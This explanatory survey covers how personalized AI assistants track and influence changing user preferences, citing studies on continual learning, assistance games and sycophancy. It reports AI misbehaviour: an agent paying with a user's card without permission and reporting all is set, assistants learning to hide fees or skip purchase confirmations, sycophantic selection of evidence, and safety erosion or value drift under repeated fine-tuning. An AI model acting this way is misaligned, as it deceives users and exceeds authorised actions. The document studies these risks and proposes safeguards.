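| Method | Accuracy on reversed genres | Accuracy on genres left out |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter from the first batch only | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| New adapter trained on the whole history | 51.4% | 64.7% |
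| WASP with updates | 100% | 99.7% |

Retraining on the whole history did no better than chance on reversed genres, probably because each genre had two old ratings and two new ones that contradicted them. WASP's near-perfect scores show that weight updates can replace one preference and keep the others. But the conditions were favourable, because users rated films explicitly and the system had trained on 96,000 examples in which ratings that went against one of the four preferences always reflected a real change. In everyday use, people may act against a preference that hasn't changed, as Maren might if she skipped a donation only because money was tight.

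Gains on real data were much smaller. When the system wrote product reviews in a user's style, the first batch of the user's history raised a word-overlap score from 0.279 to 0.329. All later updates together raised it only to 0.336, so keeping up with changes in the user helped far less than the first batch did, at least for review writing.

A model can also be trained on a user's replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability a model gave each word of its answer with the probability it would have given that word had it already seen the user's next message. If the user replies "too formal", formal words become less likely given that reply, and training lowers their probability in future answers. In one test, a simulated user switched after 250 interactions from wanting concise, casual answers to wanting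 detailed, professional ones, and the model soon reversed its style. In another, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones. The simulated users were other language models, which responded to each answer far more reliably than Maren would.

### What should follow the user and what should stay fixed

The same method would also learn from a user who rewarded flattery or kept asking for dangerous instructions. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it cannot by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. An assistant that retrains on its user's reactions therefore needs some commitments that those reactions cannot change. Here is one way to divide these commitments for Maren.

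| Subject | Follows Maren | Stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwelcome news | How gently the assistant puts it | The news is true, and she is not misled about it |
| Money | Which causes and savings plans to support | No payments beyond what she has authorised |
| Health | How much detail and how many reminders she wants | Clear warnings of urgent danger |
| Other people | Tone and formality | No help in defrauding or injuring them |

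Honesty belongs in the fixed column partly because Maren's preferences are useful evidence only while the assistant tells her the truth about what she is choosing. If she reacts badly when she hears about the fee on her savings plan, an assistant that learns from her reactions could learn to stop mentioning such fees. She would then keep a plan she would have rejected had she known about the fee, and her apparent satisfaction would reinforce the omission.

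"Fixed" here means that one user's data cannot change the commitment. Developers may still need to correct a safety rule that turns out to be wrong. A long list of fixed rules would also lock users into the developer's values, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

Building this division into a model is harder than defining it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes reward models that split the score into a user-specific part and a universal part. If a developer adds the two parts together, a strong personal preference can outweigh a universal standard. For example, an honest answer that gains 2 points for honesty loses to a flattering one that gains 3 for pleasing the user. For honesty to be a fixed commitment, the flattering answer has to be ruled out before any scores are compared.

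Chen and colleagues suggest keeping safety constraints in frozen layers and preferences in light adapters. This would make personal changes easy to remove, but the model's safety behaviour could still change, because the adapter's output combines with that of the frozen layers. Alssum and colleagues cite evidence that malicious LoRA training can erode safety. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) describes a more restrictive design, in which all users share one adapter and each user's data only rescale its components. A user can therefore move the model only in directions the developer has already trained. That makes testing easier, though some combination of those directions could still be harmful.

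*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data is harmless. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage compounds over successive rounds of fine-tuning, while earlier defences cover only one. If each weekly update preserved 99% of a model's remaining safe refusals, only about 7% of the original refusals would be left after five years. Real losses may not be this steady, but a test that allows a 1% loss each week is inadequate because the losses can accumulate. The developer should compare every new version with the original model rather than with last week's.

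### Could the model's own values shift?

Repeated training might also change the model's own goals, beyond what it has learned about the user. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on language-model agents that keep learning, describes several ways this could happen. Developers choose the training data before release, but afterwards the data come from the model's work, which may reward bad habits. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when their employers reward billable hours. A model might also reflect on conflicts between its goals, settle them by ranking one above the others, and store the conclusion. If many copies share memories or weight updates, one copy's new values could spread to the rest.

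These are mostly arguments by analogy, and the post offers little direct evidence of such shifts in deployed assistants. The first is the most plausible for Maren's assistant, because it requires only that training on her reactions reward something slightly different from serving her well. According to the post, all the risks are much worse when nobody can read what has changed and when updates are unbounded, so that the model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post suggests a little character training, which reinforces the model's intended values, before each updated version goes back into use. Continual learning would also help, because a developer could quickly correct a newly discovered fault.

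ProgressGym's restart rule is another way to limit the drift. The developer keeps the tested model frozen and, at each update, builds a new adapter for Maren from a dated record of her current preferences, so errors in the weights cannot accumulate across updates. She can remove an outdated preference by deleting its entry from the record. Errors in the record would remain after every restart, just as retraining could not free Bob from lock-in when the developer asked for his preferences at the wrong moment.

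## When should an assistant ask, and what work falls to the user?

Rebuilding Maren's adapter from a dated record works only if the record is accurate, and an assistant compiles most of that record by watching her. Suppose that in year five Maren, who has been vegetarian since the assistant began serving her, orders chicken soup twice in one week. She may have given up vegetarianism, she may be making an exception because she has the flu, or she may be buying the soup for her daughter, with no change in her own preference. All three explanations fit the orders, and the right dinner for next Friday depends on which one is true.

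Waiting helps a little, because if Maren has the flu, the orders will stop within a few weeks. But orders for her daughter could continue for years and look exactly like a change of diet. Evidence can distinguish two explanations only when they would lead to different behaviour. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in records of real online activity, where a sudden burst of interest may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a lasting interest.

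An assistant can also look for statements that a preference has changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a language model to check each piece of feedback for phrases that signal a change, such as "used to like X, but", and to separate them from conditions, such as "I like X when tired". The check is sensible and takes little compute, but it can't detect a change until Maren mentions it.

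### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which an assistant and its user share a reward function that only the user knows at first. It calls the players the human and the robot and writes the reward as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ represents the human's preferences. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it after observing the human's actions. Because the players share the reward, both can gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, although the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

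In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot sees her choice and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the true value is 0.52. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes she is choosing as if she were alone concludes only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that she cares about both, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

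So a user who wants good help may have to choose things she wouldn't otherwise choose, just to be understood. This work helps her only if the assistant interprets the choice as she intends.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the human's preferences, $\theta$, fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets them change every round. Its benchmark is the total reward the human and assistant would have earned with the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one for how the human signals each preference and one for how the assistant responds. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% of that benchmark (exactly $1 - 1/e$), minus a loss that becomes negligible per round over a long enough game. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most researchers believe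 they are different.

The result is encouraging in principle, but its conditions are demanding. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas Maren's assistant rarely finds out how good a hotel was. The human also follows an algorithm that seldom changes how she signals, so that the assistant can keep up. The guarantee is meaningful only over the very long run. With three options on each side, and taking the formula at face value, the loss term exceeds all the reward available in 60 monthly bookings, so the guarantee gives Maren no assurance over five years. Finally, the sequence of preferences has to be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

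### Helping someone who is still finding out

Assistance games assume that the human fully knows her own preferences, but Maren didn't when she took the manager's job. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who learns what she likes by trying things. In each round, she suggests an option based on her experience so far, and the robot carries out either that option or another. She then learns how rewarding the chosen option was, while the robot sees her suggestions but never the rewards.

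If a person already knows what she likes and only occasionally chooses wrongly, an assistant can pick whatever she has chosen most often, and it will stop making mistakes after a limited number of them. The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose Maren wants to replace running. She knows she enjoys cycling half the time. She doesn't know that she would enjoy swimming 70% of the time, and on her first visit the pool is packed. If she always picks whatever has worked best so far, she never swims again. An assistant that books her most frequent choice then sees her choose only cycling and keeps booking it. Her first swim has a 30% chance of going badly, so there is at least a 30% chance that they settle on cycling for good.

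Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had 50 turns at four options. One type of person usually repeated the option with the best record and sometimes tried a random one. With a robot that correctly modeled this strategy, the pair got 2.1 more successes than the person did alone. They got 4.0 fewer than the person alone when the robot assumed the person already knew the best option. For four of the five learning strategies tested, help based on that assumption was worse than no help.

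The person who was easiest to help repeated an option after a success and switched after a failure. This strategy does rather badly alone, but the robot can infer from each switch that the last choice disappointed her. With help, she came close to the best score that any strategy achieved alone. When the robot could choose between acting and letting her act, it learned to try all the options for her, watch what she chose, and then stick with her apparent favourite.

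All these people were simulated, and their underlying tastes never changed. The robot could also override a request, which few users would accept from an assistant they had asked to book a bike. The assistant could still use the idea with Maren by suggesting the pool once more, on a quiet morning, and then asking how it went.

### When a question pays

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule for such questions: estimate how much better the assistant could act with the answer, subtract the cost of asking, and ask only if something is left over. For a stored preference with a chance $p$ of having lapsed, an error that costs $L$ and a question that costs $c$, the rule in its simplest form is to ask when

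$$p \times L > c.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a stored preference has a 2% chance of lapsing each month. A question causes Maren 1 unit of trouble and always gets a correct answer, while acting on a lapsed preference causes her 10. After $n$ months without confirmation, the chance that the preference has lapsed is $1 - 0.98^n$. Once that chance exceeds 10%, asking causes her less trouble on average than acting without asking.

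| Months since she last confirmed it | Chance it has lapsed | Expected loss if an error costs 10 | Expected loss if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 11.4% | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| 34 | 49.7% | 4.97 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 50.7% | 5.07 | 1.01 |

If the penalty for an error is 10, as it might be for the Easter donation, the assistant should ask in the sixth month. If the penalty is only 2, as it might be for the choice of airline snack, the assistant should wait until the 35th month to ask.

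The answer depends heavily on the assumed 2% monthly chance that a preference changes, and no study gives that figure for everyday preferences. At 5% a month, the assistant would first ask about a high-stakes preference in the third month, and at 0.5% in the 22nd.

The table also counts the benefit of each answer for only one decision. If Maren makes the same booking every month and errors go unnoticed until the assistant asks, each answer also helps prevent errors in the following months, so an assistant that considers one booking at a time asks too rarely. When each error is a loss of 10, her average monthly loss from questions and errors combined is 0.65 if the assistant asks every six months and 0.53 if it asks every three. When each error is a loss of 2, the best interval is seven months rather than 35.

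This is the main argument Chen and colleagues make in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* for scoring a whole course of interaction instead of single outputs. They accept the objection that single-output tests are cheaper and easier to reproduce, and propose adding the longer evaluation to those tests. They also concede the more serious objection that a system rewarded for later outcomes may learn to steer the user's beliefs and attention towards them.

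An assistant can also learn from the user's corrections, which may reduce its need to ask questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares what the assistant would learn from a question with what it would learn by acting and letting the user fix the result. If the user can easily fix it, acting may be better. A developer can therefore reduce the number of questions by having the assistant draft the donation without sending it or choose a hotel with free cancellation. But Maren can correct only the errors she notices, and she overlooked the fee on her savings plan for years.

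A life event changes $p$ at once. Suppose Maren confirmed her flight preference two months before her daughter's birth, and the birth has a 30% chance of overturning it. The chance that the preference has lapsed jumps from 4% to 33%, so the assistant should now ask if an error would be 10 times as bad as the bother of a question, but not if it would be only twice as bad. The birth might add only one percentage point to the chance that her preference for vegetarian meals has lapsed, so the assistant needn't ask about that. A single open question can also cover several preferences. If the birth bears on four of them, and an error on any one would be 10 times as bad as the bother of a question, then asking "What will this change for you?" is worthwhile when each has just over a 2.5% chance of having lapsed, provided that her answer covers them all.

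Still, the day of a diagnosis is a bad time for a long list of questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites studies of office work and computer use in which the harm from an interruption depended on its timing. Questions also compete for the user's attention, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models as a limited resource shared by several tasks. If the assistant stored 200 high-stakes preferences and checked each one twice a year, Maren would face 400 questions a year. The assistant therefore has to rank its questions, and it can often keep working on something else while it waits for a reply.

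How often to ask is itself a preference, and assistants handle it badly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that assistants had more trouble getting actions right, such as whether to check with the user first, than getting the style of a reply right. Assistants with a memory file kept up better with changed preferences, but they also applied rules from one context to another. For example, if Maren said "stop asking me" about lunch, such an assistant might also stop asking about money.

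### Asking again after the advice has been used

The best time to ask Maren about a result may be after she has lived with it. BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, asks users to rate a chatbot conversation a second time at that point. It sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. If the user later opens an email on the same topic whose wording overlaps heavily with the conversation, BITE shows her the old exchange and asks for the new rating.

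In the two-week study, most changes in trust were downward. Relevance ratings changed even more often than trust ratings, in 54 of the 71 pairs, and a third of those changes were upward. With only eight participants, one or two frequent raters could account for much of the pattern. BITE also captured 111 conversations that never received a second rating. These may have turned out differently, because BITE followed up only where it found a matching email.

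A second rating can reflect what users have learned about the advice since the first, as the interviews show. One participant followed a chatbot's recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected. Another raised a rating after checking the answer against several research papers. Neither case means that the person's preferences had changed, so an assistant that receives a lower second rating should ask why before it edits the user model. The repeated surveys also made one participant warier of the chatbot's flattery, so the study itself may have caused some of the lost trust.

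### Permissions and the workaround that stays

The value of a question depends on uncertainty, but an assistant may need to ask even when it is certain of the answer. Long and Chilton describe an agent that has been told to book a conference flight and finds that the company's payment account has expired. It pays with the user's own card, which is saved on the booking page, and reports that all is set. The user authorised the flight but not the choice of card. That choice was hers, so the agent needed to ask even if it was 99% sure that she would agree.

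Their SPEAR principles name five things that a user and an agent have to keep working out:

- **Specification:** what the user wants
- **Process:** when the agent should act, ask, defer or pause
- **Evaluation:** how the user can tell whether it succeeded
- **Adaptation:** what the agent should carry forward from past use, and what it should leave behind
- **Recalibration:** how the user adjusts her trust and habits to what the agent can really do

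The first three come from *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), which applies them to a single cycle of request and result. Adaptation and recalibration extend that cycle over time.

Adaptation can turn a one-off permission into a rule. In a second version of the story, the agent does ask, and the user replies, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip it proposes the same card, and she accepts because it is quickest. After a few trips she is routinely lending her employer money and filing claims to get it back. She approved every step but never decided on the arrangement. Long and Chilton would have the agent ask whether to switch back once the company account works again.

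*Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a riskier version, in which an assistant, over many conversations, comes to treat a user's liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming purchases. It recommends asking which tasks, tools and periods a stored preference may govern, and whether the preference is advice or an instruction to act. Maren's permission could then be recorded as "personal card, this booking only", and would expire automatically.

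Recalibration leaves some of the work to the user. After a dozen good bookings, she may read only the summary instead of checking the itinerary. She may also assume that the assistant has saved a preference when it hasn't, so Long and Chilton suggest that the assistant tell her plainly when a choice applies to only one booking. SPEAR is a position paper built on older research into how people use computers. Its examples are persuasive, but Long and Chilton do not test whether people would answer these prompts or dismiss them.

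### How far ahead the user must plan

So far the assistant has been trying to serve Maren. If it instead tries to maximise how much she uses it, she has to do more of the work herself. In Shirali's music example, the listener has to turn down a singer she enjoys before the algorithm will switch to the calm music she wants for work. How far ahead she must plan for this to be worthwhile depends on how close the two kinds of music are in value.

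Let calm music be worth $r_b$ to her and the singer $r_a$, with $r_b$ the larger. She multiplies the value of each further step by $\gamma$, a number below 1. If she always accepts the singer, she gets $r_a/(1-\gamma)$ in total. If she refuses once and the algorithm switches to calm music, she gets nothing now and $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards. Refusing is better when $\gamma > r_a/r_b$. Shirali expresses this as an effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which has to exceed

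$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}.$$

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 5, she needs to look just over two steps ahead. If the singer is worth 8, she needs just over five steps, and at 9, just over ten. She has to look furthest ahead when the temptation is nearly as good as what she really wants. This formula applies when other users' habits push the algorithm firmly towards the singer. If enough people share her tastes, she can steer the algorithm without looking that far ahead.

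A button that lets her signal disinterest with little effort lowers the burden, because she can identify herself without refusing every song. The button helps less when the algorithm gains more from ignoring her wishes. With values of 10 and 8 and an effort of 1 per click, the critical horizon falls from 5 to 2.2 steps if the singer holds her for 12 minutes and calm music for 10. If the singer holds her for 30 minutes, it falls only to 4.2.

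Shirali also applies the model to chatbots, giving the example of a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode may keep people talking longer but delay their progress. The listener in the model knows exactly what each option is worth to her, unlike Chan and colleagues' learners, so real users probably face a heavier burden than the formula implies. The most direct remedy is to change the system's objective, for example to long-term benefit, though Shirali notes that this often requires inferring states of mind that no system can observe directly.

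### Control over the memory

The assistant can start a correction by asking Maren a question, and she can start one herself if she has access to its memory. Correcting it is far easier for her when the memory is text than when it is stored in trained weights, which she can't read. Both forms of control have drawbacks.

| Control | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Maren sees that "hotel near a running path" dates from year one | At ten seconds each, 200 entries take over half an hour |
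| Correct | She changes it to "hotel with a pool" | She has to notice the error first |
| Limit | She keeps her diagnosis out of anything to do with work | The assistant may book her a work trip with too much walking |
| Withdraw | She marks the Easter donation as no longer wanted | A trace of her former faith stays on file |
| Delete | She removes every mention of the church | The assistant may suggest the donation again |

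*HabitusMem* (2026) illustrates the difference between withdrawal and deletion. In one of its cases, the agent had to avoid several suggestions that all relied on a preference the user had withdrawn, each in different words. The agent could recognise all of them because its record named the preference and marked it as retracted. If the preference had been deleted, the agent would have had nothing to recognise them by. Withdrawal is therefore better for Maren if she wants an assistant that adapts as she changes, but if she doesn't want anyone to learn that she left a church, she is better off with deletion. Only she can decide which matters more, so an assistant should offer both and explain the difference.

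Users give up more privacy as the assistant's help improves. To notice that Maren has changed, an assistant needs a dated history of her health, money, religion and family, and some of that history concerns people who never agreed to be included. BITE kept browsing records on the user's device and requested only those from between a conversation and its follow-up, at the moment when the reason for asking was clear. Most of the eight participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as choosing individual pages. Finer control requires users to make more decisions, which take up the same limited attention as the questions about their preferences.

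Some users won't want the work of correcting an assistant. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, 12 researchers who used chatbots for their work designed ways to correct them, including sliders and maps, but they also counted deliberately not engaging as a way to respond. An assistant should therefore not record an unanswered question as a yes. If Maren ignores three messages about her savings plan, the assistant's record of the plan is still unconfirmed, and the chance that it is out of date keeps rising.

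### Measuring success over months

Finding out whether any of this works will take long trials, and the existing ones are short. The controlled chatbot trials that Mitchell and colleagues review lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and willingness to disclose personal information, mostly with questionnaires. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people, and they warn that scores a program infers from someone's writing are weak substitutes for asking that person.

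Twelve weeks is too short to test how an assistant handles change. At the illustrative rate of 2% a month, about three out of 50 preferences would lapse in that time, compared with about eleven over a year. A year-long trial could randomly assign users to an assistant that never asks, one that asks on a schedule, or one that asks after life events. The researchers would count the actions that relied on a lapsed preference, the days until each correction, the unchanged preferences that the assistant dropped, and the minutes each user spent answering. They would also need a way to detect lapsed preferences that doesn't depend on the assistant's questions, such as an interview every few months. Otherwise, the group that is never asked would seem to have no lapsed preferences.

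People who leave such a trial can distort its results. Suppose 40 of 100 users are unhappy with their assistant and half of those quit. Among the 80 who remain, only 25% are unhappy, so the assistant seems to have improved. Researchers can reduce this distortion by paying people for a final interview even if they have stopped using the assistant. Mitchell and colleagues point to two problems that payment doesn't solve. People may behave differently when they know that someone is logging their conversations, and those who agree to a year of logging may not resemble those who refuse.

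## What happens when the assistant also changes the user?

Suppose in year four Maren's faith is weakening, though she has told nobody. A week before Easter, her assistant drafts the usual donation with a short note about how much the church's mission work means to her. She reads the note, half agrees with it and sends it. The assistant records another donation, and the next year it drafts the same note more confidently. Its record now suggests that her faith has been steady, partly because the note it drafted helped sustain that faith.

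The assistant learns from Maren, its answers affect what she thinks and does, and it then learns from the result. It can influence her even without an incentive to change her, such as those Carroll and colleagues found in training objectives, because repeating her old values back to her may be enough to slow changes in them. Because of this loop, her record also no longer shows what she would have done without the assistant.

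### One user and one assistant

Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind put this loop into equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Most of their work concerns populations, but the simplest case has one user. Her values are $V$, the user model contains $M$, and the environment $E$ stands for the values that would suit her present conditions. All three can be pictured as positions on a line, and a dot marks a rate of change:

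$$\dot V = w(E - V) + \alpha(M - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $w$ is how fast the user adapts to her environment, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its user model, and $\lambda$ is how fast the user model catches up with her.

Suppose the environment moves at a constant speed $v$. Eventually all three move at that speed and stay a fixed distance apart. Two steps give the distances:

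1. The user model moves at speed $v$ only if $\lambda(V - M) = v$, so it trails the user by $v/\lambda$.
2. The user moves at speed $v$ only if $w(E - V) - \alpha(V - M) = v$. Substituting $v/\lambda$ for $V - M$ gives her own lag:

$$E - V = \frac{(\alpha + \lambda)\,v}{\lambda w}$$

With the simulation defaults of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the lag is $40v$, so the user holds the values that suited her conditions 40 time steps ago. Without the assistant's influence, she would be 20 steps behind.

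| Assistant's pull ($\alpha$) | User model's learning rate ($\lambda$) | User's lag behind the environment | User model's lag behind the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | $20v$ | $10v$ |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $40v$ | $10v$ |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $120v$ | $10v$ |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $24v$ | $2v$ |

A user model that learns faster does less harm, because it pulls the user towards more recent values. The first three rows are more troubling, because the gap between the user and the user model is $v/\lambda$ whatever $\alpha$ is. The model fits her equally well whether the assistant has no influence on her or has put her 100 steps further behind, so a developer who checked only that fit would see no difference.

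The user might not notice either. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people are less likely to use an assistant that matches them less well, and they set the probability of use to $\exp(-\gamma(V-M)^2)$. At their default sensitivity ($\gamma = 5$) and a steady drift of 0.002 per step, the gap between $V$ and $M$ is 0.02, so the probability of use is 99.8%.

The lag grows if the assistant also controls what the user finds out. In an extension of the equations, a fraction of what she learns about her environment comes through the assistant and is shaped by its user model. If that fraction is one half, then with the default numbers she ends up 90 steps behind instead of 40, because the assistant pulls on her more strongly and she has less direct contact with the world.

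### Sudden changes

Maren's life also changes abruptly, as it did with the diagnosis. To study such shocks, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, each with an assistant and with values on 60 dimensions. A user's utility depended on how well their values fit the environment. The researchers shifted the environment suddenly and counted the steps until the users' average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistant's pull was stronger, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below 0.1.

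In a separate run of 150 steps, a larger shock came at step 30. Users with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly. Users with $\alpha = 0.5$ got stuck far from the new environment but kept using their assistants, because user and assistant had become outdated together and still matched. The researchers call this a trust trap.

"Trap" is too strong a word, at least for a single shock, because they prove that the effect of any shock eventually dies away in their basic equations. In the equations for one user, with the default $\lambda$ and $w$ and no noise, 37% of the original displacement remains 120 steps after the shock if $\alpha$ is 0.5, compared with 6% if it is 0.1. The more strongly influenced user takes about 350 steps to reach 6%. If a step were a week, that would be nearly seven years, which is effectively permanent for Maren's purposes. But nobody knows how long a step is, because none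 of the parameters come from measurements of people.

In the equations, sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when this isn't warranted, is a number $s$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the mismatch is hidden from the user. With a gap of 0.5 between user and user model, the probability of use is 29% if the user sees the whole mismatch and 88% if $s$ is 0.9. She therefore keeps delegating to an assistant that works from outdated values. But in these equations the probability of use affects only her utility. The assistant pulls on her values just as strongly if she uses it less or stops using it. A better version would make $\alpha$ depend on use, and sycophancy would then also slow the change in her values.

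The researchers also simulate a remedy in which the assistant's pull weakens whenever the user's values are far from those that suit her environment. This works well only if the user model also learns faster at such times. Otherwise the model stays near her old values, and the assistant pulls her back towards them once its pull returns to normal. A real assistant could not apply the rule directly, because that would require knowing which values suit her new life.

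### What the equations take for granted

Tomašev and colleagues use "alignment strength", or $\alpha$, to mean how strongly an assistant's conversation draws the user towards its record of her past, and they concede in a footnote that the term may not be standard. They prove that when the environment drifts steadily, the user does best as $\alpha$ approaches zero. This isn't an argument against assistants that are aligned in the ordinary sense, because an assistant that booked Maren the right hotel and left her values alone would be well aligned in that sense and have an $\alpha$ of zero.

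The theorem also follows almost directly from its assumptions. In the equations, the assistant can only hold the user back, and it performs her tasks according to values older than her current ones. The equations leave out any good it might do, such as telling her about the fee on her savings plan.

Whether a lag is a loss depends on $E$, which defines the well-adapted values. The researchers acknowledge that attachment to the past could protect people if society drifted towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights. For a single user, comparing her with herself avoids this problem. The assistant's share of her lag is $\alpha v/(\lambda w)$, or 20 steps in the default case. This measures the assistant's influence, whether or not that influence is good for her.

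If the world stops changing, a pull towards the past fades as the user model catches up with the user, but a pull towards the developer's own values persists. Suppose the user model moves towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer at a rate of 0.1, the same rate at which it learns from the user. With the default $\alpha$ and $w$, the user then settles halfway between those values and the ones that suit her environment.

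### How agreement misleads

A sycophantic assistant can change what a user believes without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in how data is selected. The assistant picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and she updates her beliefs as though they were a fair sample.

Suppose Maren thinks her joints hurt only after running in cold weather, when in fact they hurt after any long run. She gives her theory a 50% chance of being right. Her assistant tries to help by finding three painful runs in her log that all took place on cold days. If half of her painful runs were on cold days, three chosen at random would all be cold one time in eight, whereas under her theory they always would be. If she treats the three runs as a random sample, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to 89%, and three more such examples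 raise it above 98%. She reasoned correctly from real runs, but she didn't know how the assistant had chosen them.

An assistant with memory has more of a user's views to agree with. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as an answer that defers to a user's stored beliefs or attributes when the question calls for a neutral, factual reply. If those beliefs are years old, the assistant may be deferring to views the user no longer holds. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) identifies a related failure, *relational schema lock-in*, in which the assistant's understanding of a user from past interactions overrides her current instruction without her permission. It contrasts this with ordinary sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. If Maren asked for a gentle email and got a blunt one because she had always liked them blunt, that would be lock-in.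 She would probably notice the blunt email, but she would be less likely to notice if an explanation of a church dispute were tailored to her former faith.

### Weeks and months of use

The newest experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They reported asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. Most had used AI mainly for productivity, so an assistant can apparently affect someone's social life without acting as a companion.

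The effects on loneliness were small and only moderately certain ($\beta = -0.10$, $p = 0.03$), and participants knew which group they were in. Two weeks after they had gone back to using AI, the difference in loneliness persisted and was, if anything, larger ($\beta = -0.16$, $p = 0.02$). Perhaps the break restarted friendships or habits that lasted. The experiment measured how people felt and behaved, so it does not show whether their values changed.

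Studies that follow people for longer provide weaker evidence about cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But users chose how much to use the service, so people whose friendships were already failing may have turned to chatbots more. Also, only 439 users took the second survey, and the statistical correction for the dropouts depends on assumptions about why they left.

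*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences about whom to talk to, even when they had not chosen that support. The trial's participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on personal, non-personal or open topics, by text or by voice. All nine groups used the chatbot, so comparing them can show the effect of topic or voice but not the effect of using a chatbot at all.

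Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated the effect of an assistant's agreement. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI sessions or discussed personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Approval might do harm in these dilemmas, which included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep. People with the affirming version came to see AI as nearly as good a source of personal advice as friends and family. The gap between their ratings of the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. People with the affirming version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

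Several feared effects did not appear. The affirming version did not make people less intellectually humble than the neutral version did, or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Its effect on advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, which is some evidence against the effect growing with each conversation. People did feel increasingly understood by the AI, even though the chatbots remembered nothing between sessions.

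The trial measured something closer to reliance than to values. In the DeepMind equations, a user who takes more of her advice from the assistant gets more of her information through it, and this lengthens her lag even if the assistant never tries to persuade her. Three weeks is too short to tell whether that happens. Letting users choose a style may not prevent it. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They chose it mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to, and they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

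### A week of real conversations

Trials assign people to a chatbot, so they can miss what users seek out for themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or let it make decisions that depend on personal values. They call these risks forms of *disempowerment potential* because a conversation can pose them without causing actual harm.

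Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the AI endorsed what the user already thought and seldom because it made something up. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, so an assistant used to book flights carries less of this risk than one used to discuss a marriage.

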